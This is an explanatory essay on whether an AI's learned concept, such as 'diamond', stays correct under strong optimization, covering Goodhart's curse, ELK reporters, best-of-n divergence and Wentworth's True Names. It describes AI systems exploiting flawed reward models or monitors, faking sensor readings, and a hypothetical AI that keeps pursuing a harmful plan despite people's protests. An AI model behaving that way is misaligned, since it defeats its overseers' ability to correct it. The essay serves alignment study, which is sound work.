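# Whether a correctly identified concept stays correct under strong optimization

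## What it means to identify a concept and then optimize for it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some alignment proposals have two steps. Engineers first find the variable inside a trained system that corresponds to something people care about, such as "diamond" or "good outcome". They then have the system choose the actions that score highest on that variable. A concept here is any internal variable or function that a system uses to sort or score states of the world.

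Suppose the variable matches human judgment on every case people have checked. A powerful search for high scores will go far beyond those cases, and it may find some where the two differ. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think that finding the right concept is most of the difficulty, while others think that keeping it correct under extreme optimization is an additional, harder requirement. Both sides often use the same thought experiment, a machine whose only task is to make diamonds.

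### The diamond maximizer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He picked diamond because, unlike human values, it has a short, physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of how many neutrons it has. The agent's score for a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

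According to Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer*, any similarly crisp definition would work as long as it has no unforeseen maximum, meaning that nothing people would refuse to call diamond scores higher than diamond does. A definition written by a chemist plausibly meets this condition, but it is disputed whether a concept that a machine has learned from examples does.

Yudkowsky still considered the problem open and very hard, and he took this as evidence that the difficulty of alignment does not come only from the complexity of human values. Even without rival agents or any need for the machine to reason about itself, he thought one large obstacle remained, which was telling the machine which part of its own model of the world represents diamonds.

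That picture is its world model, the part of a system that represents and predicts the world. The machine receives camera images, which don't show individual carbon atoms, so the model has to infer the atoms, as it would infer the contents of a closed box. A quantity that a model infers but never observes directly is called a latent variable. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sketch such a model as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Some variables may be coarse (whether the diamond is in the room) and others very fine (the voltage on a particular wire).

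An instruction to make diamonds must refer to the right latent variable. Yudkowsky's companion article *Ontology identification* points out that if it refers to images of diamonds instead, the machine can satisfy it by taking control of its own webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to a concept that humans use. Sometimes this is easy. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the AI stores what occupies every point in space. A short program can loop over the points and report the diamond's location in the person's terms, but translations for other concepts may not be this short.

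*Ontology identification* works through a harder case, in which the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their machine's world model, carbon is an object of type 6, and diamond is any type-6 object bonded to exactly four others. When the machine encounters experimental evidence for nuclear physics, the commonsense response is to conclude that carbon was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to keep making diamonds. But a machine that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms can't form that hypothesis. Its simplest explanation of the data is that a giant computer, built out of atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera, so it sets about maximizing diamond in the universe outside that computer.

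Even the sensible reinterpretation involves a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. A concept formed before anyone knew of neutrons does not determine whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's written definition happens to include it.

Human concepts are latent variables too. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people value the actual state of the hidden variables in their world models, not their own estimates of that state. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy is not satisfied by a false belief that the stranger is happy. Similarly, a perfect fake does not give the owner of a diamond what they want, even if nobody ever finds out. An AI that learned only from people's rankings of pictures of possible worlds might conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. A variable that someone values may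 also correspond to nothing outside their head, as when they value the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another world model, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" should mean.

### Three meanings of "correctly identified"

Saying that an AI has correctly identified "diamond" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about optimization are sometimes just using different meanings.

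Identifying a concept can mean that the AI's concept agrees with people's on ordinary cases. This is the easiest sense to test and the weakest. Christiano and colleagues show why with an example in which people check on a diamond by video. They compare two versions of a "reporter", an added component that answers questions about what an AI's world model contains. The direct translator reports the model's latent variable for the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give identical answers wherever the human labels are right, so training on those labels cannot tell them apart. If somebody replaces the diamond with a fake too good for a human viewer to spot, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. A search for plans that the simulator approves would tend to find such fakes.

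*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A student who answers ten well-chosen questions about a concept has probably grasped it, because examiners know the usual ways of getting it wrong. But a model may get it wrong in a way that no examiner thought to check.

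In a second sense, an AI has identified the concept if its concept refers to actual diamonds, even if it detects them with a fallible method. A jeweller with a thermal probe may accept a piece of moissanite, a different mineral that conducts heat about as well, but will admit the mistake when a laboratory report arrives, because the jeweller meant diamond all along. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* similarly distinguishes a diamond that actually stays in the vault from one that merely appears to. Even when the concept refers to the right thing, the result of optimization depends on how the agent uses its detector. An agent that treats the reading as fallible evidence might distrust one that looks too good, but an agent that simply picks the plan with the highest reading may well end up with large amounts of moissanite instead of diamonds.

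The third sense is agreement on every case that could arise. In the usual notation, from Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, V is the target, which people actually want maximized, and U is the proxy function that the AI maximizes instead. If U equals V on every case, then whatever maximizes U also maximizes V, so a concept identified in this sense stays correct under strong optimization.

Optimizing a proxy U instead of the true value V does little harm if U is close to V everywhere. Suppose U is never more than ε away from V. Let a be the option that maximizes U, and b the one that maximizes V. Then V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε, where the middle step holds because a maximizes U. So V(a) falls short of the best possible value by at most 2ε, however powerful the search. Wentworth makes this point in a comment on his own essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), where he writes that Goodhart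 problems "are about generalization, not approximation". (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.) A proxy is dangerous when it is perfect on familiar cases but badly wrong on a few strange ones.

If a "correct" concept is one that agrees with people's verdicts on every case, then it cannot break under optimization, but it is hard to show that any concept is correct in this sense. Checking cases one at a time cannot establish such agreement, which also presupposes that people have a verdict on every case. The dispute is about concepts that are correct in one of the two weaker senses. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a primer, describes an AI's concept of "tree" as one that "binds to" reality if it lets an agent recognize new trees and predict their properties. The concept will be somewhat imprecise, because abstraction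 discards detail. It can therefore be useful for real trees and still give wrong results on things unlike anything found in a forest.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

A detector's average-case accuracy is the share of cases it judges correctly when the cases come from some usual source. Its worst-case accuracy is how well it does on the case it handles worst. Suppose a diamond detector is wrong about one stone in a million. Someone who tests it on 1,000 random stones has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a mistake, but a search over a billion stones from the same source will find about 1,000 mistakes.

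The average accuracy is 99.9999% whichever direction those mistakes go, but their direction determines whether they matter. If all 1,000 are real diamonds that the detector rejects, the search loses almost nothing, since it has plenty of others to choose from. If just one is a lump of glass that the detector scores above every real diamond, the search returns the glass, because a maximizer picks the highest-scoring item.

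A planner can also invent cases that the usual source would never supply, and the one-in-a-million figure does not cover them. People can already build inputs, called adversarial examples, that a learned system misjudges but random testing would almost never find.

For these reasons, researchers who expect very strong search tend to ask for worst-case guarantees. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Alex Flint and his co-authors require a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", but they let it answer "no" when the truth is "yes". This matches the asymmetry above, since a false alarm means a missed opportunity, while a false approval may be what the search selects. They also require the reporter to answer "yes" at least once outside the set of easy cases, because otherwise it could memorize its training answers and answer "no" to everything else. Christiano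 and colleagues defend the worst-case standard by arguing that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail, with little warning, soon after that stops being true. The standard is demanding, and some of the positions below in effect deny that a well-built agent would ever search for its own worst case.

### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure selects its outputs for a high score. A simple example is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model, scores each one with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, there is no selection. As n grows, the selected output scores higher and becomes less typical of the original model.

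The usual measure of that drift is the KL divergence. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the original model and q(y) is its probability after selection, the KL divergence of q from p is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when selection has changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an output that selection has made ten times as likely enters the average as log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

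The standard figure for the divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. We can derive it by giving each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original model's outputs that score no higher. Ranks are uniform under the original model. The best of n draws has a rank below t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability tⁿ, so selection multiplies the density at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the selected outputs. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats.

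*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better one nearly always, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. For n = 1,000, that holds if every output has a probability far below one in a million, as is common with long texts.

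KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so large differences in search look small on this scale. Choosing the best of a billion draws gives at most 19.7 nats, little more than three times the figure for a thousand. Exposure to rare errors grows much faster. If one output in a million is an error, the best of 1,000 draws is an error at most 0.1% of the time, since selection can only keep an error if the draws contain one. For a billion draws, the same reasoning sets no useful limit on the error rate. Experimenters often plot the proxy and the target against KL divergence, and call it overoptimization when the proxy keeps rising while the target falls.

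### Five positions

Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that staying correct under optimization is a separate and harder requirement than identifying the concept, because a powerful search for high U selects for cases where U exceeds V. Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that a sufficiently precise formulation of a concept, which he calls its True Name, keeps working however hard anyone optimizes for it. Alex Turner argues that an agent can act on a concept without searching for whatever scores highest on it. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) aims at an AI that makes many diamonds without necessarily maximizing them. Others would limit the search, either with mild optimization that stops well short of the maximum or with conservative strategies that stay close to examples people have already approved. Some doubt that there is a correct answer for the most extreme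 outcomes, since human concepts formed without such cases and may not extend to them.

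## The case that robustness is a separate, harder requirement

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a general fact about estimates. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even if the method doesn't tend to overrate any particular option. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high by chance, and usually both contribute. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

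### The optimizer's curse

The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* retells Smith and Winkler's simplest case. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With a thousand such options the highest estimate averages about 3.2, and with a million about 4.9. When the options differ in true value, the disappointment shrinks as the gap between them widens, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). This is because a clearly better option tends to have the highest estimate regardless of the random errors.

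A person can be disappointed by the option they pick without being harmed by picking it. In the example above, every option is worth the same, so the person who picks the highest estimate loses nothing. A comment on the post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes this objection and adds that if some options are better than others, people who optimize will still do better on average than people who don't. That is right if all the estimates are equally noisy.

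Yudkowsky's example in *Goodhart's Curse* has unequal noise. Five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions averages about $12.30, which is 0.32 of the larger standard deviation above a bad action's true value. Each bad action's estimate therefore has a probability of about 0.63 of falling below it, and all five do so with a probability of 0.63⁵, or about 0.10. The agent therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten. Its estimate for the action it picks averages about $99, but that action's true value averages about −$17. An action picked at random would lose $5 on average.

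### From noisy estimates to learned values

The next step is to replace the noisy estimate with a learned concept, a proxy U for the target V that an AI has learned from human judgments. U always gives the same plan the same score, so its errors are not noise in the ordinary sense. But the engineers don't know where the errors are, so to them, searching over plans resembles choosing among uncertain estimates.

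The *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, states the result formally. Suppose the score U is an unbiased estimate of the true value V for every option. Let a be the option that maximizes U, and b the one that maximizes V. Then E[U(a)] ≥ E[U(b)] = E[V(b)] ≥ E[V(a)], where E is the expected value. The equality holds because b depends only on V, and U is unbiased whatever V is. So the chosen option's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

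This is the reasoning behind Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky's name for the tendency of a powerful search to find the places where U exceeds V. An AI can find these places without intending to cheat anyone, because errors are one source of the high scores it looks for. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it can find smaller loopholes. Gradient ascent, which improves a plan through small steps that raise the score instead of listing options one by one, also follows the errors in the score upward. Yudkowsky expects the worst trouble among plans where value learning worked poorly, since they resemble the five bad actions with very noisy estimates.

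The inequality proves only that the true value is expected to fall short of the score, not that the true value will be low. Yudkowsky credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which a visible quantity and a hidden one are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. Choosing the highest visible value is then the best way to get a high hidden value, and the result is probably very high. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Later work, such as Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, tries to say when maximizing a proxy does harm.

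*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that U and V will always differ, because training falls short of even a perfect objective for three reasons. The model can't represent every function, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best solution. The paper concludes that developers need to limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much. The premise about training is sound, but it concerns average-case errors, not the error on the plan that scores highest. Nobody has measured the gap between U and V, and it could be harmless, so the case for a limit rests on caution.

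### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. This is the optimizer's curse again, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.
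- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A straight line may fit a short stretch of a curve well and then miss the rest of it. Or the world itself may work differently there, as when wind speed stops following its usual relation to height above a certain layer of the atmosphere.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register doesn't improve anyone's learning. This can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly.
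- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

How many of these remain after an AI has correctly identified a concept depends on what "correctly" means. If the AI's concept of a diamond only agrees with people's on ordinary stones, all four remain. The extremal kind is the most worrying because it starts with good agreement on ordinary cases. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns to value happiness from smiles and ends up making tiny molecular smiley faces.

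If the concept refers to actual diamonds, the AI gains nothing by feeding false pictures to its own camera, which removes that form of causal failure. But noise, unfamiliar materials and sellers of fake stones can still mislead its detector.

If the concept agrees with people's verdicts on every possible case, it contains no errors for a search to exploit. The AI still has to predict what its plans will lead to, and the optimizer's curse applies to those predictions. Other agents can also lie to it about the facts. It can learn from these mistakes because events will eventually show that a prediction was false. But if its idea of a good outcome is wrong, it can get exactly what it was aiming for and have no reason to think it made a mistake.

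### Treating the concept as an uncertain estimate

An obvious reply is that the AI should treat U as an uncertain estimate and be wary of scores that look too good. Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy of this kind, which uses Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and adjusts noisier estimates more strongly.

This works very well in Yudkowsky's example if the agent knows that true values average −$5 with a standard deviation of $15, and knows how noisy each estimate is. If it treats the true values and the noise as normally distributed, it should multiply each estimate's distance from −$5 by 15²/(15² + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The factor is 0.98 for the precise estimates and 0.022 for the noisy ones. A bad action would then need an estimate of about $770 to be chosen, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value.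 This would almost never happen, even if the agent had a million bad actions to choose from.

Yudkowsky objects that the remedy needs a correct prior and correct figures for the noise, and that a wide search will find any flaws in these too. Suppose the agent in the calculation takes the noise in the bad estimates to be $50 when it is actually $100. A bad action then needs an estimate of only about $200 to win. This mistake does more harm as the search widens. The agent picks a bad action about 7% of the time when five are available, about 74% of the time when there are a hundred, and almost always when there are a thousand.

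The *AISC team report* gives a practical reason to expect such mistakes. The best-scoring actions usually differ greatly from those designers have data on, so the agent has to use prior information to judge how reliable the proxy is for them.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection concerns what the AI is uncertain about. *Goodhart's Curse* adds a third quantity, T, between V and U. T is the formal target that programmers give the AI, hoping it means V, and U is now the AI's estimate of T. As the AI learns more about T, U gets closer to T, which removes the errors from estimating T badly. But this doesn't bring T closer to V.

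In his example, programmers define T by reference to human brains. The young AI knows little about brains, so it treats human behaviour as evidence about T. If people tell it not to kill the housecat, it complies. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out that T requires giving people heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want" under the definition. People shout at it to stop, but their protests give it no new information about T, so it continues. T was wrong from the start, but while the AI was uncertain about T, it avoided the cases where the error mattered.

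One could instead pick a target that the AI can never be sure about. Yudkowsky answers that if no evidence can settle what the target is, people's protests may not count as evidence either. An AI could also stay cautious about everything that might be bad, but it might never act. Its programmers would be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe, and a strong search would favor options they had wrongly judged safe. Yudkowsky sees more promise in mild optimization.

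### How much the heroin example proves

The example shows that uncertainty about T is no substitute for getting T right. The AI reasons correctly, and the protection disappears because the AI learns more. Anyone who relies on this kind of uncertainty therefore needs a reason to think it will last for as long as T and V differ.

But the example assumes that T is wrong in a way that makes a terrible plan score highest. It doesn't show that every target people could define has this flaw. A guard can also be imperfect and still work, if it underestimates the danger only of plans that score too low for the AI to choose. Yudkowsky himself writes that moral uncertainty "may not scale well to superintelligence", which is weaker than saying it must fail.

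In some cases, acting on a proxy does no damage. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent must choose an arm of a slot machine without knowing which arm pays, and never sees the result. The best it can do is pull the arm most likely to pay, which is also what it would do if it treated the most likely reward function as certain and maximized it. Expecting harm requires further assumptions, such as that human values are complex and that learning methods tend to favour simple reward functions.

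Abram Demski's post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* identifies another assumption the defenders make. Bayesian methods often get their strong guarantees by assuming that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, but an AI's list of possible human values may not include the right one. A commenter replies that the list doesn't need to include the right one. It's enough that whenever people's real values would rule out a plan, at least one hypothesis on the list rules it out too. The AI would then see its hypotheses disagree and ask its overseer before going ahead. Christiano and colleagues suggest the similar practical measure of training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

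The response in the same discussion is that asking questions has a downside, so the AI will eventually stop and optimize hard for whatever mixture of hypotheses remains. If a hypothesis that favors paperclips and one that favors staples have equal weight, nothing in particular pushes the AI to satisfy both. In the heroin case, a single hypothesis under which heroin was very bad could have blocked the plan, but the definition of T lets the brain scan eliminate every such hypothesis. The safeguard therefore depends on the rule for when a human objection stops counting as evidence. Yudkowsky shows that a natural-sounding rule can fail, but he does not prove that people couldn't write a better one.

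### When a system has reason to exploit its overseers

The argument so far has been about an agent that searches for plans, but the training process that produces an agent is also a search. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Gleave and McLean (2023) apply the argument to training. Most alignment proposals use "helper" models to train or check a main system. Gleave and McLean argue that the danger depends on whether the main system can exploit a helper's mistakes and whether it has an incentive to do so.

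The incentive is strongest when the helper's score is the training signal. The standard example is a reward model, which learns from people's judgments to score an AI's outputs. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. The main system doesn't have to plan any deception, since gradient descent alone can lead it to exploit these mistakes. Gleave and McLean rate the risk as high for reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge answers that are hard to check. They rate it low to medium for training an AI to imitate human demonstrations, where the goal is to match the examples rather than get a high score, but they expect that method to stop improving at around human ability.

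A helper that only inspects the finished system puts less pressure on its own weak points. But if a system fails the check, a lab that has spent a lot of money on it will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard it, which is also a form of selection. If a check wrongly passes one bad system in twenty, a lab that submits twenty bad systems has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent.

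These risk ratings are the authors' judgments, and they assume that the helpers make exploitable mistakes. In 2023 the authors estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve this problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. The authors note that people can keep correcting a helper during training, but this fails if the main system finds mistakes faster than people can fix them or learns to fool the people too. If they are right, the accuracy a concept needs depends on how it is used. A detector for "diamond" might be reliable enough to monitor an AI but fail once engineers start training the AI to activate it.

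### Whether the worst-case standard includes robustness

The worst-case standard that Christiano and colleagues set covers only part of resistance to strong optimization. It concerns how the AI works inside, so a method has to succeed whatever kind of world model training produces. A single clear failure is enough to reject a proposal. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions from the Alignment Research Center, says that the center's researchers could describe such a failure for every training strategy they had thought of.

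A failure counts only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A human simulator that reports a swapped diamond as still there meets these conditions if the AI's world model represents the swap. If the world model also represents the fake as the real diamond, the reporter's wrong answer reflects an error in the world model, which the standard doesn't cover. The standard also leaves out objects that are neither clearly diamonds nor clearly something else. Christiano and colleagues say they are not working on Goodhart problems or on milder forms of optimization, although they expect some of these issues to come up along the way.

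They still hope that a solution would help build a reward signal that "we would be happy for an AI to maximize". They propose scoring futures by plain facts, such as whether people are safe and still able to make their own choices, and leaving harder questions about values to people in the future. If it becomes unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, they argue, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need a correct answer for such cases. The concept then has to be right in fewer situations, but a strong search could still find errors in those that remain.

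Christiano and colleagues themselves give an example of that trouble. A very capable marketer picks a ten-second advert that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing ever looks wrong to that person, so plain questions about their safety would not reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI compare many futures that looked equally good in advance, including ones where the person saw a different advert. In almost all of them the person has no interest in paperclips, which gives the AI a reason to distrust the one where they do. They call this their best current guess and say it needs much more work. The AI would also have to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and a solution to their original problem might not make that possible.

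## The case that the right concept does not break

Wentworth thinks that no gap worth exploiting remains between a score and the true value once people have found a concept's True Name, a mathematical formulation robust enough to withstand hard optimization. He first wrote "precise" and changed it to "robust" after a reader pointed out that precision was not the property that mattered.

### The leaking radio

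*Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the idea with a secure electronic device that gives off a radio signal. The designers don't want eavesdroppers to learn anything about its internal signals, so they make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with them. But correlation only picks up straight-line relationships. Suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks the signal's square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the signal is 0. In Wentworth's example, an adversary recovers information with fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four signal values.

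The designers could instead require zero mutual information between the radio signal and the secret. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form their relationship takes. If it is zero, the signal is independent of the secret, and so is anything an adversary computes from the signal, however much computing power they have. A very small leak is tolerable too, because processing the signal can't add information about the secret. If the signal carries 0.01 bits about a secret coin flip, nobody can use it to guess the flip correctly more than about 56% of the time.

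Wentworth doesn't think people always need a True Name to succeed. The one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people got encryption wrong many times, often disastrously. He argues that without a True Name, people who got alignment wrong might not find out until it was too late.

A True Name doesn't have to describe the valued thing directly. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel. Competitive markets and sellers' reputations mostly solved this problem without anyone writing down a formula for a good nail. Wentworth hopes for a similar "pointer" to human values, which a machine could use to generate the right formulation of them.

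One reader objected that markets produce good nails only in familiar conditions, and would stop doing so if factory owners became clever enough. Wentworth replied that the mathematics of markets specifies the conditions under which they work. Knowing those conditions is useful, but it doesn't make markets robust to any amount of optimization. Yudkowsky worries about cases like a seller clever enough to get around the market.

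### Objections to the radio example

Nobody can confirm by measurement that mutual information is exactly zero. If someone flips two independent fair coins three times each, both may land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those flips is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. More flips would shrink the error, but no finite number of them would prove that the mutual information is zero.

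Wentworth answered that engineers can design for a property they can't test for in general. No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, but programmers still write software that avoids infinite loops. The critic replied that programmers can read their code, while engineers only have samples of how a physical device behaves. Another reader suggested a thick lead wall, which reduces the signal to within whatever tolerance the designers need. This is a good answer for radio because physicists know how lead absorbs radio waves. Engineers can read every weight in a neural network, but to make a similar argument about "good outcome" they would need a theory of how the weights represent that concept.

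Another objection is that two signals can each be uninformative but together reveal the secret. Suppose the secret is one bit, the device's electricity use varies with a random bit, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when those two bits differ. An adversary who measures only one of these signals learns nothing about the secret, but one who measures both learns it for certain. The one-time pad has the same structure, with the electricity use as the key.

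The definition survives this objection if the designers apply it to everything an adversary can observe, taken together. But they then need a complete list of those observations, and they may overlook the device's vibrations or magnetic coupling between its parts. A sympathetic reader of the essay concluded that a True Name protects against unforeseen uses of known channels, but not against unknown channels. He therefore thought True Names were valuable for organizing a safety argument, but not enough to withstand unlimited optimization.

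The radio example shows that some concepts have True Names, but it gives no reason to think that "good outcome" does. Some critics think human values are too messy to have one, and Turner argues that an aligned agent doesn't need one.

### Small errors everywhere

A True Name can be approximate. If a proxy is never more than ε from the target, the plan that maximizes the proxy is worth at most 2ε less than the best plan. Suppose ε is 1 and the best plan is worth 100. That plan scores at least 99 on the proxy, and a plan worth 97 scores at most 98, so the worse plan can't be chosen, however many plans the search covers.

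Now suppose one of the ten trillion plans breaks the rule. It is worth −100, but the proxy scores it 101.5. No other plan can score above 101, so the search picks this one and loses 200, even though the average error over all the plans has barely changed.

This is why Wentworth regards Goodhart failures as failures of generalization. Weight was a reasonable guide to the value of a factory's output when the factory made ordinary nails, but stopped being one when it started making lumps of steel. For the same reason, Maier and colleagues' premise that training never makes the proxy exactly equal to the target isn't enough to show that maximizing the proxy does harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy is badly wrong somewhere the search can reach.

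People therefore need a reason to trust the proxy in cases nobody has checked. Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In AXRP episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he compares this to early physics. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the law connecting them was evidence that he had the right concepts.

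In his research on financial markets, Wentworth found a formulation that failed such a test. Some theorems suggest that any system nobody can exploit for free money acts as if it were maximizing a single utility function. Nobody can exploit an ideal market this way, but it doesn't maximize a single utility function. A market that goes from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each may then trade them one for one or two for one, depending on which traders became richer along the way. The theorems assumed that such history doesn't matter, so although they were precise, they didn't describe every system people had hoped they would cover.

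### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Finding True Names one at a time is slow. Wentworth points out that Claude Shannon, whose information theory introduced mutual information, spent about ten years formalizing a handful of concepts. The work would be easier if the world determined which concepts a mind learns, since an AI would then learn many of the same concepts people do.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions. Wentworth told AXRP that he expects this, and that these abstractions are mostly the ones people use. He thinks they consist mainly of information that matters far away from its source. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference to someone across the field, because noise in the air drowns out their effects, but the tree's height and location do. Similarly, six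 numbers are enough to describe the position and orientation of a closed water bottle, although it contains an enormous number of particles.

His telephone theorem makes part of this precise. It shows that, in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, information stays relevant over long distances only if it passes almost perfectly from each place to the next. At the time of the interview, the mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents.

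Wentworth also cites how quickly babies learn words. There are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples. A learner that considered every way equally likely would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled images, but a baby needs one or two. This is strong evidence that babies already have likely candidates in mind, but they could share those candidates because their brains are alike as well as because they live in the same world. Neural networks are better evidence for convergence between people and machines. Wentworth notes in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that networks of several designs represent trees with a single neuron or a simple combination of a few.

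If the hypothesis is true, identifying a concept could do much to make it robust. Finding "diamond" in an AI's world model would mean finding the same variable that people have, rather than one that only matches it on the training examples. The variable would also summarize a real pattern in the world, which would be a reason to expect it to apply to new cases.

How far it would apply is a separate question. Wentworth thinks of "fish" as a cluster of similar things with a well-defined centre and no sharp edge. He places whales near the edge. Two minds could share this cluster and still disagree about whales. A search for extreme cases may well end up near or beyond such edges. In a reply to *Alignment By Default*, another researcher adds that natural concepts depend on the learner as well as the world. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it rarely occurs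 to them, partly because brains look for patterns localized in space.

Much of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about this hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects it and expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to humans, at least where it matters.

### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* describes how an AI might come to pursue human values without any special alignment technique. Developers first train a system to predict large amounts of data, and it learns a model of human values because this helps it predict people. They then train it on rough labels of what people want. The labels are only a proxy, but the easiest way for the system to predict them may be to use the model of human values it has already learned.

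This requires labels of the right quality. Labels that are too poor won't lead the system to human values, but if they are too informative about how people produced them, the system can learn to predict the labelling process itself, including its mistakes. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that avoids both problems.

He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance that training would then use it. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought it would most likely fail because developers would keep whichever systems seemed to work, and so select for systems that look aligned.

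Wentworth later said that readers had missed a distinction between human values and the things people care about, such as trees and other people. He was confident that those things are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values are. He said his 70% was the probability that the hypothesis and the claim about the things people care about were both true, and he raised it to at least 85%. An AI could therefore share every concept people use to describe a good outcome and still rank outcomes differently.

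This path can succeed even without a concept that survives unlimited optimization. Wentworth wrote that alignment by default is unlikely to be highly reliable or to hold up as systems become more powerful. His plan was to use one AI, at roughly human level or somewhat above, to find better ways to align its successors. That AI would have a basically correct model of human values, but people couldn't be sure that it did.

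### What the theorems about natural latents guarantee

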